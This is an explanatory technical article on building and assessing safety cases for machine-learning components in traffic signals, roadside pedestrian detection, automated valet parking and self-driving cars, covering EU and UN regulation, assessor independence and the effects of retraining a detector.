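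The controller can accept the program's recommendation only within these limits, and the program must have no way to change them. A bad recommendation can then cause longer queues, but it cannot shorten the yellow light. If the controller fails and shows conflicting greens, the monitor takes over. As with any isolated component, the city can retrain the program without redoing the safety argument.

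Two limits are easy to forget. The first is a maximum waiting time, because pedestrians who wait too long may cross on red. The second is a limit on dangerous queues, such as one that reaches back over a railway crossing or onto a motorway. A separate detector should measure the queue there, and the controller should clear it regardless of the recommendation. With these limits in place, the developers have a reasonable case for usage level D.

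### The camera that watches the crossing

The network's "crossing occupied" result needs a different argument because it changes a safety timing. If the network misses a slow walker, the controller gives the cars a green light too soon. The pedestrian signal is already red by then, so the lamps show a permitted combination and the conflict monitor does not detect the error.

Existing rules let detectors influence this timing. Caltrans' *Pedestrian Control Features* (2026) normally bases the clearance time, from the end of the walk signal until conflicting traffic may go, on a walking speed of 3.5 feet (1.07 metres) a second. Engineers should consider 2.8 feet (0.85 metres) a second where older or disabled people routinely cross. The rules also let automatic detection adjust the time to the pedestrian's actual speed or to when the crossing is clear.

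In Australia, the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Smart pedestrian crossings* (2023) gives detailed rules for such a crossing. After the walk signal, a "don't walk" signal flashes for at least four seconds. It keeps flashing while the detectors register someone on the road, up to a maximum that engineers calculate from a walking speed of 0.8 or 1.0 metres a second. It ends sooner if the four seconds have passed and the detectors have registered nobody for three seconds. The cars then stay at red for at least two more seconds.

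Four seconds is far too short to cross most roads, so this minimum relies on the detectors to protect nearly everyone who starts late. The table shows what happens on a 12-metre crossing if detection fails and someone steps off the kerb just as the walk signal ends:

| Cars stay at red for at least | Slowest walker who gets across | Distance left at 0.8 m/s | Distance left at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
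| 6 s (4 s flashing, then 2 s) | 2.0 m/s | 7.2 m | 9.0 m |
| 12 s | 1.0 m/s | 2.4 m | 6.0 m |
| 15 s | 0.8 m/s | 0 m | 4.5 m |

The short minimum reduces unnecessary waiting for drivers. In trials, fixed timing typically held cars for more than ten seconds longer than necessary when pedestrians walked briskly, and the Queensland department expects drivers to obey the signals better when they wait less. The department also protects the crossing against broken detectors. Detectors should fail in the "occupied" state, and the controller uses the maximum time when a detector has a known fault. The controller or the traffic centre looks for detectors that count too many or too few people. Each carriageway has two detectors, so faults reduce the crossing time to the minimum only if both fail in the "unoccupied" state, which the department considers extremely unlikely.

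That is a reasonable judgement for two radar units, the only kind of carriageway detector that Queensland had approved when it published the guideline. It does not apply to two cameras that feed one neural network, because the network may miss the same wheelchair user in both images. Counting would not reveal the problem either, because the daily totals would look almost normal if the network missed only wheelchair users.

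### Claims for the junction

The example junction should therefore have a stricter rule, under which the camera network can lengthen the crossing time but never shorten it below the time a conventional crossing would provide. For a 12-metre crossing and a walking speed of 1.0 metre a second, the minimum is 12 seconds. The controller extends the crossing time to at most 24 seconds, enough for someone who walks at 0.5 metres a second.

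The top claim is that no error in the camera network gives pedestrians less time than a conventional crossing. It needs five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The controller holds the cars for at least 12 seconds, whatever the network reports | Code review; tests with every possible result and every change of result |
| Twelve seconds is what a conventional crossing would provide here | Measured width; the local rule on walking speed; a survey of who uses the crossing |
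| The network cannot change the minimum or any other safety timing | Review of connections and access rights; attempted changes |
| A missing, late or damaged result counts as "occupied" | Tests with unplugged cables, delayed messages and frozen images |
| The conflict monitor works without the network | Conflict tests with the network switched off and overloaded |

Frozen images need particular attention because they can hide a change on the road. If a camera keeps sending its last picture of an empty road, the network correctly reports that picture as "empty" and the message arrives on time, even when the road is no longer empty. Developers can detect this by checking that each image has a new time stamp from the camera's sensor and shows the small random changes that every real camera produces from one image to the next.

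The survey matters because a conventional crossing time may be too short. If the junction is next to a care home, the developers should raise the minimum from 12 seconds to 15, based on a walking speed of 0.8 metres a second, rather than rely on the cameras to protect the residents.

Before people start to cross, the network at the example junction may add a pedestrian's request but must not cancel one from the push button. Queensland permits optional detectors on the pavement that cancel a request if nobody seems to be waiting. The department describes wrong cancellation as their major risk, since some people may then cross without a signal.

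### The remaining hazard

People who need more than 12 seconds still depend on the network. Suppose the junction has 500 pedestrian phases a day, and somebody is still on the road after 12 seconds in one of every 200, or about 900 times a year. If the network misses one such person in 1,000, cars get a green light with someone on the crossing about once a year. With Queensland's four-second minimum, somebody might still be on the road in half of the phases, and the same network would cause about 90 such events a year. Most would not injure anyone, because drivers starting from a standstill usually see a person in front of them.

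Whether one event a year is acceptable depends on what the city claims. If it claims only that the junction is no worse than a conventional one, it needs no failure rate for the network, since a conventional crossing would have released the cars in all 900 cases. If the city presents the extension as a safety function with a rating, the failure rate is too high even for SIL 1. One failure a year is about one in 9,600 hours, and SIL 1 allows fewer than one in 100,000 hours. To meet SIL 1, the network could miss at most one slow walker in about 10,400. Under the zero-failure rule, the developers would need about 31,000 slow crossings without a miss to show this. 100 such junctions would produce that many crossings in roughly four months. Someone would also have to establish, without using the network, when a person was there.

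The more modest claim is vulnerable to changes in pedestrians' behaviour. The Queensland department warns that pedestrians may start to cross during the flashing signal once they learn that it is extended for them. If the network then missed them, they would have less than 12 seconds to cross, and the comparison with a conventional crossing would no longer be fair. The city should therefore count late starters before and after it installs the cameras.

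Adding a radar as a second channel would reduce the remaining hazard, because its weaknesses differ from the camera's. Glare can blind a camera, while a simple Doppler radar detects only moving objects and so can stop detecting a person who has fallen. Queensland's approval test for radar uses a target that represents a child of five or six, so the radar may miss a smaller child. Heavy rain can trigger the radar, but a false detection only delays the cars.

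Neither sensor helps after the 24-second maximum. The controller needs this limit because a stuck detector could otherwise block the road indefinitely. If the sensors still detect someone when the limit is reached, the controller could keep the cars at red for one more period and alert the traffic centre, where an operator can look at the picture.

### What a car can do with the junction's information

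A junction's cameras may detect a pedestrian whom a parked van hides from an approaching car. ISO lists object detection outside the vehicle among the direct influences on vehicle safety that ISO/PAS 8800 covers. However, the carmaker has no basis for assigning an ASIL to information from these cameras unless the road authority provides evidence about the neural network's development.

The usual solution is to treat the junction's message as unrated advice that can make the car drive more cautiously but never less. The car slows gently if the junction reports a pedestrian behind the van, and drives as it would have without the message if the junction reports nobody. A missed pedestrian or a broken radio link then leaves the car no worse off than at a junction without cameras. Braking gently limits the harm from false warnings.

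A car turning across a lane it cannot see would have to rely on a roadside report that the lane is empty. The road authority would first have to state the integrity of that report, meaning how often it may be dangerously wrong. This requires figures for how often the junction reports an empty lane when something is in it, and for how long the error lasts, which "accuracy of 99 percent" does not provide. The carmaker would also have to convert the integrity claim, which may be given as a safety integrity level (SIL), into a form its own safety case can use.

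The delay must have a limit as well. Suppose the camera takes 50 milliseconds, the network 100, the wait for the next message up to 100, the radio 20 and the car's computer 50. The total can reach 320 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.4 metres. The receiving car can correct for this if each message states when the camera took the picture, but only if the clocks agree. With a clock error of 100 milliseconds, the calculated position of another car at that speed is wrong by 1.4 metres. A larger error can make old information look new. If the junction's clock runs half a second fast, a message that is 800 milliseconds old appears to be 300 milliseconds old.

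A message that lists no pedestrians can mean that there are none or that a lorry is blocking the camera. The message must therefore describe the area the cameras can currently see, and the car must treat everything outside it as unknown. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, has defined a "collective perception message" with fields for the observed area and for the confidence in each object. A junction can use these fields to send the information to the car, but the format doesn't show that the information is correct.

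Finally, a named owner must maintain the roadside system. If a lorry bumps the signal pole and turns the camera by one degree, a pedestrian 50 metres away appears 0.9 metres from the true position. The owner must check the alignment, clean the lenses, announce software changes and withdraw the service when it no longer meets its stated limits. A city may have hundreds of junctions from several suppliers, and each carmaker would need an agreement that covers all of them. Organising this is probably a bigger obstacle than the delay, which engineers can measure and reduce.

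A junction can send cars radio messages showing which light is green and when it will change. The conflict monitor checks the lamps but not these messages, so after a fault the signals could be flashing while the message still shows a green light. A car should rely on such a message only if the developers have tied it to the measured state of the lamps, or if the car's own camera confirms the light.

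### When the garage drives the car

In automated valet parking, the driver leaves the car at the garage entrance and the empty car drives itself to a space. ISO 23374-1, published in 2023, sets out how a car and a garage can share this work. In one arrangement, the car finds its way with its own sensors. In another, sensors in the garage detect people and obstacles, a garage computer plans the path, and the car carries out the steering and braking commands it receives. In 2022, German authorities approved a system of the second kind, from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz, for a garage at Stuttgart Airport.

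In a garage, the roadside equipment has safety duties, since a person its sensors fail to detect may have no other protection. A garage can meet the conditions that are difficult to meet on public roads. One operator owns all the sensors, the route is short and fully known, and the operator and the carmaker can agree on the interface before the first car arrives.

Low speed also makes it easy to stop safely. Suppose the car brakes when it has received no valid command for 300 milliseconds, the brakes need another 200 milliseconds to respond, and the car then slows at 4 metres per second squared. At 10 km/h it stops within 2.4 metres of the last valid command. At 50 km/h it would need 31 metres, and stopping in the middle of a street could cause a crash.

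The garage's sensors must still detect people early enough for the car to stop in time. If the garage also takes 300 milliseconds to detect a running child and send a stop command, the car stops after about 1.2 seconds. A child running at 3 metres a second covers 3.6 metres in that time, so the sensors must cover at least that distance on each side of the path, including the gaps between parked cars. If a neural network detects people, the operator needs either a separate checker, such as a laser scanner that detects any object, or a safety argument for the network itself.

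The safety case has two halves. The carmaker shows that the car obeys valid commands and stops when it receives none, and the garage operator shows that the commands are safe. Each half depends on figures from the other. For example, if the operator assumes that every car can brake at 4 metres per second squared, someone must check that this is true on a wet ramp.

### EU law: traffic lights and cars take different routes

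The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, data quality, record keeping and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) describe two ways an AI system can be high-risk. It can be a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, or a safety component of one. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, which includes safety components for managing and operating road traffic. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says in its summary, *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, that the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, following an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus.

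The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples for road traffic. AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights in response is high-risk, but a platform that only analyses traffic flow, without directly changing the signals, is not. The junction's pedestrian detection is therefore high-risk, while the vehicle count would not be if the city used it only for statistics.

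The learned timing program is harder to classify. Its engineers can keep it out of the safety case because the monitor and the minimum times limit what it can do. The draft gives some support for treating it the same way in law, since it excludes AI that merely optimises performance and says that readers should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. But a program that changes the lights also matches the high-risk example almost word for word, and that example makes no exception for junctions with a conflict monitor, although these are standard equipment. Until the Commission settles the point, a cautious supplier would prepare for the high-risk duties.

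Classification also depends on who uses the system. Under the draft, road traffic AI is high-risk under Annex III only if a member state has formally identified the road authority or operator as a critical entity. The same camera network could be high-risk in one city and not in the next, even if the danger to pedestrians is the same. The supplier may not know which case applies, because a critical entity need not disclose its status. The Commission suggests that such an entity can require compliance in its purchase contract.

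Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products covered by certain EU laws, including the vehicle approval laws. Instead, the Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle laws. A carmaker therefore deals mainly with type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles also cover valet parking and allow the parking system to use sensors in the garage, so the approval authority has to consider more than the car itself.

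A pedestrian detector can fall under the AI Act when it is mounted on a signal pole and under type approval when it is mounted behind a windscreen. If the detector at a junction sends its results to a car, neither process automatically covers the whole chain. The city may show that its detector controls the signals safely, and the carmaker may show that the car handles valid messages correctly, without anyone showing that the detector is good enough for the car's use. The carmaker must either obtain that evidence from the city or design the car so that the evidence is not needed.

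## What assessors ask for, and what a model update reopens

Several parties may judge a safety case before a car goes on sale. An internal reviewer reads it first, a certification company may already have assessed the chip or the hypervisor, and in many countries a government authority makes the final decision. Each examines a different part of the argument, so the developers have to make sure someone examines the trained model.

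### Who assesses

ISO 26262 grades how far a reviewer must stand from the work under review:

| Level | Who reviews |
|---|---|
| I0 | The review is only recommended, but the author may not do it |
| I1 | Someone other than the author must do it |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Someone from another department or company, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product |

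The required level of independence depends on the ASIL and on the document. For the functional safety assessment, which judges the whole function, it is I0 at ASIL B, I2 at C and I3 at D. The standard therefore recommends an assessment of the ASIL B brake lamp but does not require one. The hazard analysis needs an I3 review whatever the resulting rating, because all later work depends on that rating. An assessor of a voice assistant rated QM can start by asking whether the hazard analysis reviewer knew that the assistant explains warning lamps.

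An I3 reviewer may work for the carmaker. IEC 61508, which covers much roadside equipment, is stricter at its highest level, SIL 4, where an independent organisation must do the assessment. At SIL 1, an independent person can do it.

Companies also hire certification bodies, such as exida or the German TÜV companies, to assess products and processes. An approval authority grants type approval, and it may appoint a laboratory or inspection company, called a technical service, to test and audit on its behalf. Under the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, either the authority or the technical service may assess the driving system. The United States has no type approval, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

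### What a certificate covers

A process certificate concerns how a company works, so it is not evidence that a particular detector finds stop signs. Germany's approval authority, the KBA, requires one before it approves a driverless car. The KBA's *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function* explains that the manufacturer must hold a certificate of compliance for its safety management system, the set of responsibilities and procedures it uses to find and control risks.

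A chip certificate covers the hardware's development and its protection against random faults, so running a neural network on an ASIL D chip does not make the network ASIL D. For a component certified out of context, such as a hypervisor, an assessor should ask for the safety manual and the certification report and compare them with how the car uses the component.

The United Kingdom and its approval authority, the VCA, have raised the idea of approving a complete automated driving system separately from the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises UN documents on vehicle rules, this could spare a supplier repeated assessments for different cars. However, some requirements are hard to split between supplier and carmaker, either might withhold information from the other, and legal responsibility could become unclear. Under the proposal, the system would still be validated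 in the vehicle. This is essential for a learned component because a new camera position changes every image the network receives.

### Evidence for each route

For a component that the developers have isolated, an assessor can work through the evidence in this order:

1. An inventory of everything the component shares with safety-rated software, checked against the chipmaker's documents.
2. The dependent failure analysis, with a measure for each dangerous fault and a reason wherever the engineers decided that none was needed.
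3. The ratings and safety manuals of the hypervisor, firewalls and watchdogs, with the settings used in the car.
4. Fault-injection results for each measure, from the hardware and software that will go on sale.
5. Timing results under the worst load, with the margin that remains before the deadline.
6. A list of the safety function's inputs, to show that none comes from the isolated component.

The inventory comes first because the other items depend on it. If the assessor sees a shared cache on the chip's block diagram and the inventory doesn't list it, the safety case fails even if every test passed.

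A checker needs different evidence:

1. The checker's rating. If the learned component is QM, the checker must carry the full rating of the original requirement.
2. An analysis of what the checker shares with the component, including sensors, power and training data.
3. Its coverage, meaning the share of dangerous errors that it catches, and a list of those it cannot catch.
4. The time from an error to a safe state, including the fallback's own reaction.
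5. Its false-alarm rate, and the harm that false alarms can do.

A common reason for rejection is that the checker gets its input from the component it checks, for example when the network under test also supplies the gap to the vehicle ahead that the following-distance rule uses. For redundant channels, the assessor needs items 2 and 4 for each channel and a count of the objects that both channels missed.

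When the developers include the learned component in the case, the list is longer:

1. A trace from each hazard to a requirement for the vehicle, and from there to a measurable requirement for the model.
2. The data requirements, with evidence that the data meet them and a list of gaps.
3. The development log, including the reasons for choosing this model and the checks on labelling and conversion tools.
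4. Verification results on unseen data from the target chip, reported separately for each important condition.
5. The known weaknesses, each with an action by the vehicle or a reason for accepting it.
6. A plan for monitoring the component in service.

Developers can fail this assessment by reporting a weakness in one document and not accounting for it in another. For example, the verification report might state that the detector often misses signs under snow, while the description of the operational design domain still includes snowy roads. An assessor can find such gaps by picking a few known weaknesses and asking who acted on each.

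### The UN rules of June 2026

Much of this evidence is about to become a legal requirement for self-driving cars. On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted identical technical rules under two treaties. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted and approved the rules unanimously. In a separate vote, 13 countries, including the United States, China and Canada, added the rules to a 1998 agreement.

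The rules are UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under the 1998 agreement. Countries that apply UN Regulation No. 185 recognise one another's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, describes Global Technical Regulation No. 26 as a non-binding template that each country must decide whether and how to adopt.

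Regulation No. 185 should take effect about 30 January 2027, and until then it is formally a draft. According to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the Regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties object, which would take 13 objections. It enters into force on the day it is adopted. Two sources gave dates that are too early: UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave about a month after the vote, and the transport partnership ERTICO (2026) gave late July.

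The rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task, from Level 3 upwards. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks. Driver assistance, the brake lamp and the voice assistant fall outside. A manufacturer of a covered system has four main duties:

- It must run a safety management system for the system's whole life, which the authority audits.
- It must test the system in simulation, on a track and on the road, and show that the simulation is credible.
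- It must submit a safety case, made of claims, arguments and evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- It must monitor the cars in service and report significant safety events.

The authority may also run its own tests. Assessors can choose these with the safety case's claims in mind, according to an explanation that the European Commission proposed in April, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). For example, a manufacturer that claims its car recognises stop signs in fog should expect a test in fog.

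The car must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", but the rules set no figure for this. A revision of the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, says that manufacturers should explain how they apply the benchmark and that no single approach is presumed better. Developers can therefore use crash statistics, a model of a good driver or both. Two authorities could also accept different levels of safety, and because approvals are valid across borders, the more lenient authority's decisions would affect roads in other countries.

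The guidance will arrive after the Regulation. WP.29 is due to consider it for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Assessors also face gaps in the Regulation itself. In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements with no matching assessment instruction, and assessment instructions with no matching requirement.

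### What the rules ask of machine learning

The duties apply to the driving system whether its developers programmed it or trained it, so the safety case covers a detector's data and test results, and the audit covers how the company controls retraining. The draft guidance has parts on management systems, test environments, safety cases and monitoring, but GlobalAutoRegs does not list machine learning among the guidance's subjects. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025), the draft global regulation did contain a statement on AI, which the associations of car suppliers and carmakers proposed to clarify in December 2025.

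Requirements specific to learned driving may follow. Japan proposed in October 2026 that the UN group first identify the problems of end-to-end systems, then discuss whether they need their own rules, and only then amend the text. The problems Japan named were limited insight into the system's decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the cause of a crash. The group's final draft amendments are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs, with a first set expected a year earlier. By then authorities will have assessed learned driving systems under the general text for about two years.

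They will do so with little specialised help. When the United Kingdom and Germany proposed a WP.29 group on artificial intelligence in March 2025, they warned that approval authorities and technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI*, 2025). WP.29 set up the group, but its first one-year plan proved too ambitious, and it now has until June 2027 to submit its formal document (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

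GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, from June 2026, describes risks at each stage from specification to use on the road, and seven that affect the whole lifecycle. These seven include poor documentation and "process drift", in which a team gradually departs from its approved process. The practices for managing the risks come largely from existing standards, and the later draft adds ISO/PAS 8800. This will help an auditor decide which questions to ask, but not how many snowy signs are enough. The group is writing a reference document, not a regulation, and Sweden's delegate pointed out in March 2026 that someone will still have to clarify how authorities should assess AI.

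### Who should check the manufacturer

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most cars sold in the United States, supported the adoption of the global regulation but objected to much of the draft. In comments to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, it argued that:

- nobody can yet measure the "competent and careful" driver, and the draft doesn't say how much validation is sufficient;
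- a rule that the car "shall not cause collisions" ignores blocked sensors and the physics of stopping;
- approval before sale would delay useful technology, and no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in such depth;
- independent reviewers should be allowed to work for the manufacturer, as under ISO 26262.

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, told the same consultation that safety cases "should not rely solely on manufacturer assertions" and asked for independent verification or regulator-led evaluation, according to Collision Repair Mag's *U.S. ADS Oversight*. Consumer Reports also wants manufacturers to publish or report the miles driven with the system engaged, since crash counts mean little without them.

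The two agree that the human benchmark needs measurable criteria but disagree about who can be trusted to apply them. The industry's point about capacity is sound, and the founding proposal for the WP.29 group supports it. That is a reason to train assessors, but a poor reason to leave the assessment to the manufacturer. An internal reviewer has better access to the data and the engineers, but depends on a company that loses money with every month of delay. For a learned component, dividing the work would avoid much of this conflict. Internal I3 reviewers could examine the design and the data, while an outside body keeps a set of test images that the developers never see. The outside body would not need the network's weights, so the manufacturer would reveal few secrets.

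The Alliance also warned that American courts could order manufacturers to hand over their safety cases. If a developer writes down every objection to a claim, as Assurance 2.0 recommends, an injured person's lawyer could use that list against the developer. Without legal protection for honest analysis, some companies will write less of it down, and assessors will see fewer of the known weaknesses.

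### UL 4600 and China's standard

Since 2020 the United States has had a voluntary standard for such safety cases, UL 4600, which applies to vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It has long lists of subjects that a safety case must address, including machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users. It also calls for an independent assessment, but sets no pass mark for driving. The lists make it harder to overlook a whole subject, but they can't show that the evidence on it is good enough. NHTSA is accepting comments until 31 July 2027 for new voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include a chapter on the safety case.

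China has gone further with GB 44721-2026, published on 30 July 2026, its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, as GlobalAutoRegs reports, but not to automated parking. Manufacturers must improve safety assurance throughout the product's life and carry out simulation, field and road tests, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The version summarised in IGARR's *China* (2026) combines an assessment of the safety case with conformity tests. China's delegate at the UN said the national rules were based on the global draft, with more detailed provisions. A manufacturer could therefore reuse much of one safety case under both sets of rules,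 but would still have to pass the Chinese tests.

### One retrained detector

Suppose reports from the road show that the stop-sign detector misses signs partly covered by snow. The developers add 5,000 images of such signs and retrain the network. The camera, the chip and the network's structure stay the same. An impact analysis, which ISO 26262 requires for a change to an existing system, might give this result:

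| Claim | After retraining | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's requirements follow from its hazards | Survives | Confirm that speeds, roads and weather limits are unchanged |
| The detector cannot disturb other software | Probably survives | Compare memory use; repeat the timing tests under full load |
| A separate checker stops the car for obstacles | Probably survives | Confirm that its code, inputs and independence are unchanged |
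| The data suit the task | Reopens | Check the new images and labels, and the balance of the whole set |
| The model meets its requirements | No longer supported | Repeat all verification on the target chip |
| The detector works in the car | Reopens | Repeat the driving tests that depend on sign detection |

The developers changed only the snow images, but they have to repeat the verification for every condition because retraining adjusts weights that the network also uses for dry roads. Suppose the old detector missed 40 of 1,000 deliberately difficult signs and the new one misses 25. The new one finds 27 that the old one missed but misses 12 that the old one found. If nine of those 12 are partly hidden signs at night, the overall miss rate has fallen but the claim about night driving has become weaker, which the developers can see only by comparing the results sign by sign.

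The test images also become less reliable as a test once the developers have seen which ones the network fails on. The test set for each release should therefore include enough new signs to support the claimed miss rate on their own.

The claim about the checker can fail even if the checker's code and inputs stay the same, which makes the failure easy to overlook. Labelling 5,000 images by hand is slow, so the developers might use the lidar program to label new training images. The camera network would then learn to treat objects the lidar misses as background. The two channels would miss more of the same objects, and an argument that multiplies their miss rates would no longer hold.

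Other software may also depend on how the old model behaved. If the car ignores detections with a confidence below 0.8, and the retrained network assigns lower confidence to distant signs, the car reacts later even though the network finds as many signs as before. The driving tests should therefore measure where the car begins to brake.

Before the release, the developers can run the new detector silently in customers' cars while the old one still controls the vehicle. If the two disagree on 0.5 percent of 100,000 signs, people have 500 cases to examine. This takes little effort and finds new errors on real roads, but it can't reveal signs that both detectors miss.

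The law treats a retrained model as a new product version. According to a description prepared for the UN discussions and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not keep learning on the road, and each retrained version must be validated, verified and assessed again. The manufacturer must deliver it under UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates.

The Netherlands has proposed an easier procedure, the "AI Management System", in which authorities would audit how a company handles data, training, testing and changes instead of approving each model update again. This would appeal to a company that releases a model every two weeks, because 26 full assessments a year would overwhelm any authority. However, a good process can still produce a bad model, as the nine signs at night show. As a workable compromise, the authority could agree in advance which changes the company may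 release alone, for instance a retrained network of the same structure that passes fixed limits in every condition. The company would go back to the authority for a new camera, a wider operational design domain or a failed limit.

### When the road disproves the case

A safety case can become false even if the model is never updated. Road authorities introduce new signs, lenses age, and drivers learn to trust a system they used to watch. UL 4600 therefore uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if no one has been hurt.

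The evidence needed to refute a claim depends on the claim's form. In the isolation argument, the claim is that the brake lamp always lights within one second, so a single log entry with a delay of 1.2 seconds refutes it. The stop-sign claim is a rate, at most one miss in 500, so refuting it requires a count. Suppose the cars in a fleet pass 100,000 mapped signs in a month and miss 150, which is within the limit of 200. If 60 of those misses happened at the 5,000 signs that the cars passed in snow, the miss rate in snow was one in 83, six times the limit. The developers should set a threshold for each condition in the safety case and have people check a sample of the misses, because a sign that workmen have removed also looks like a miss.

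The official reports would not contain most of this. According to the Alliance's comments, the draft's reporting thresholds are an injury that needs medical attention or a car that needs towing, and a missed stop sign usually causes neither. General warning signs also have limits. In research that the European Commission presented in October 2026, following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Given a random crash and a random normal drive, the measure ranks them in the wrong order about one time in nine. It can help to show that a fleet is driving more riskily, but it does not identify the component responsible.

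Once the snow claim has failed, the manufacturer must act before the retrained detector is ready. It can immediately remove snowy roads from the operational design domain, but this change needs its own evidence, because the car must now detect snow reliably and stop or hand over control before it reaches the first covered sign. If the car can't do that, the safe choice is to switch the function off in regions where snow is forecast until the new version has passed.
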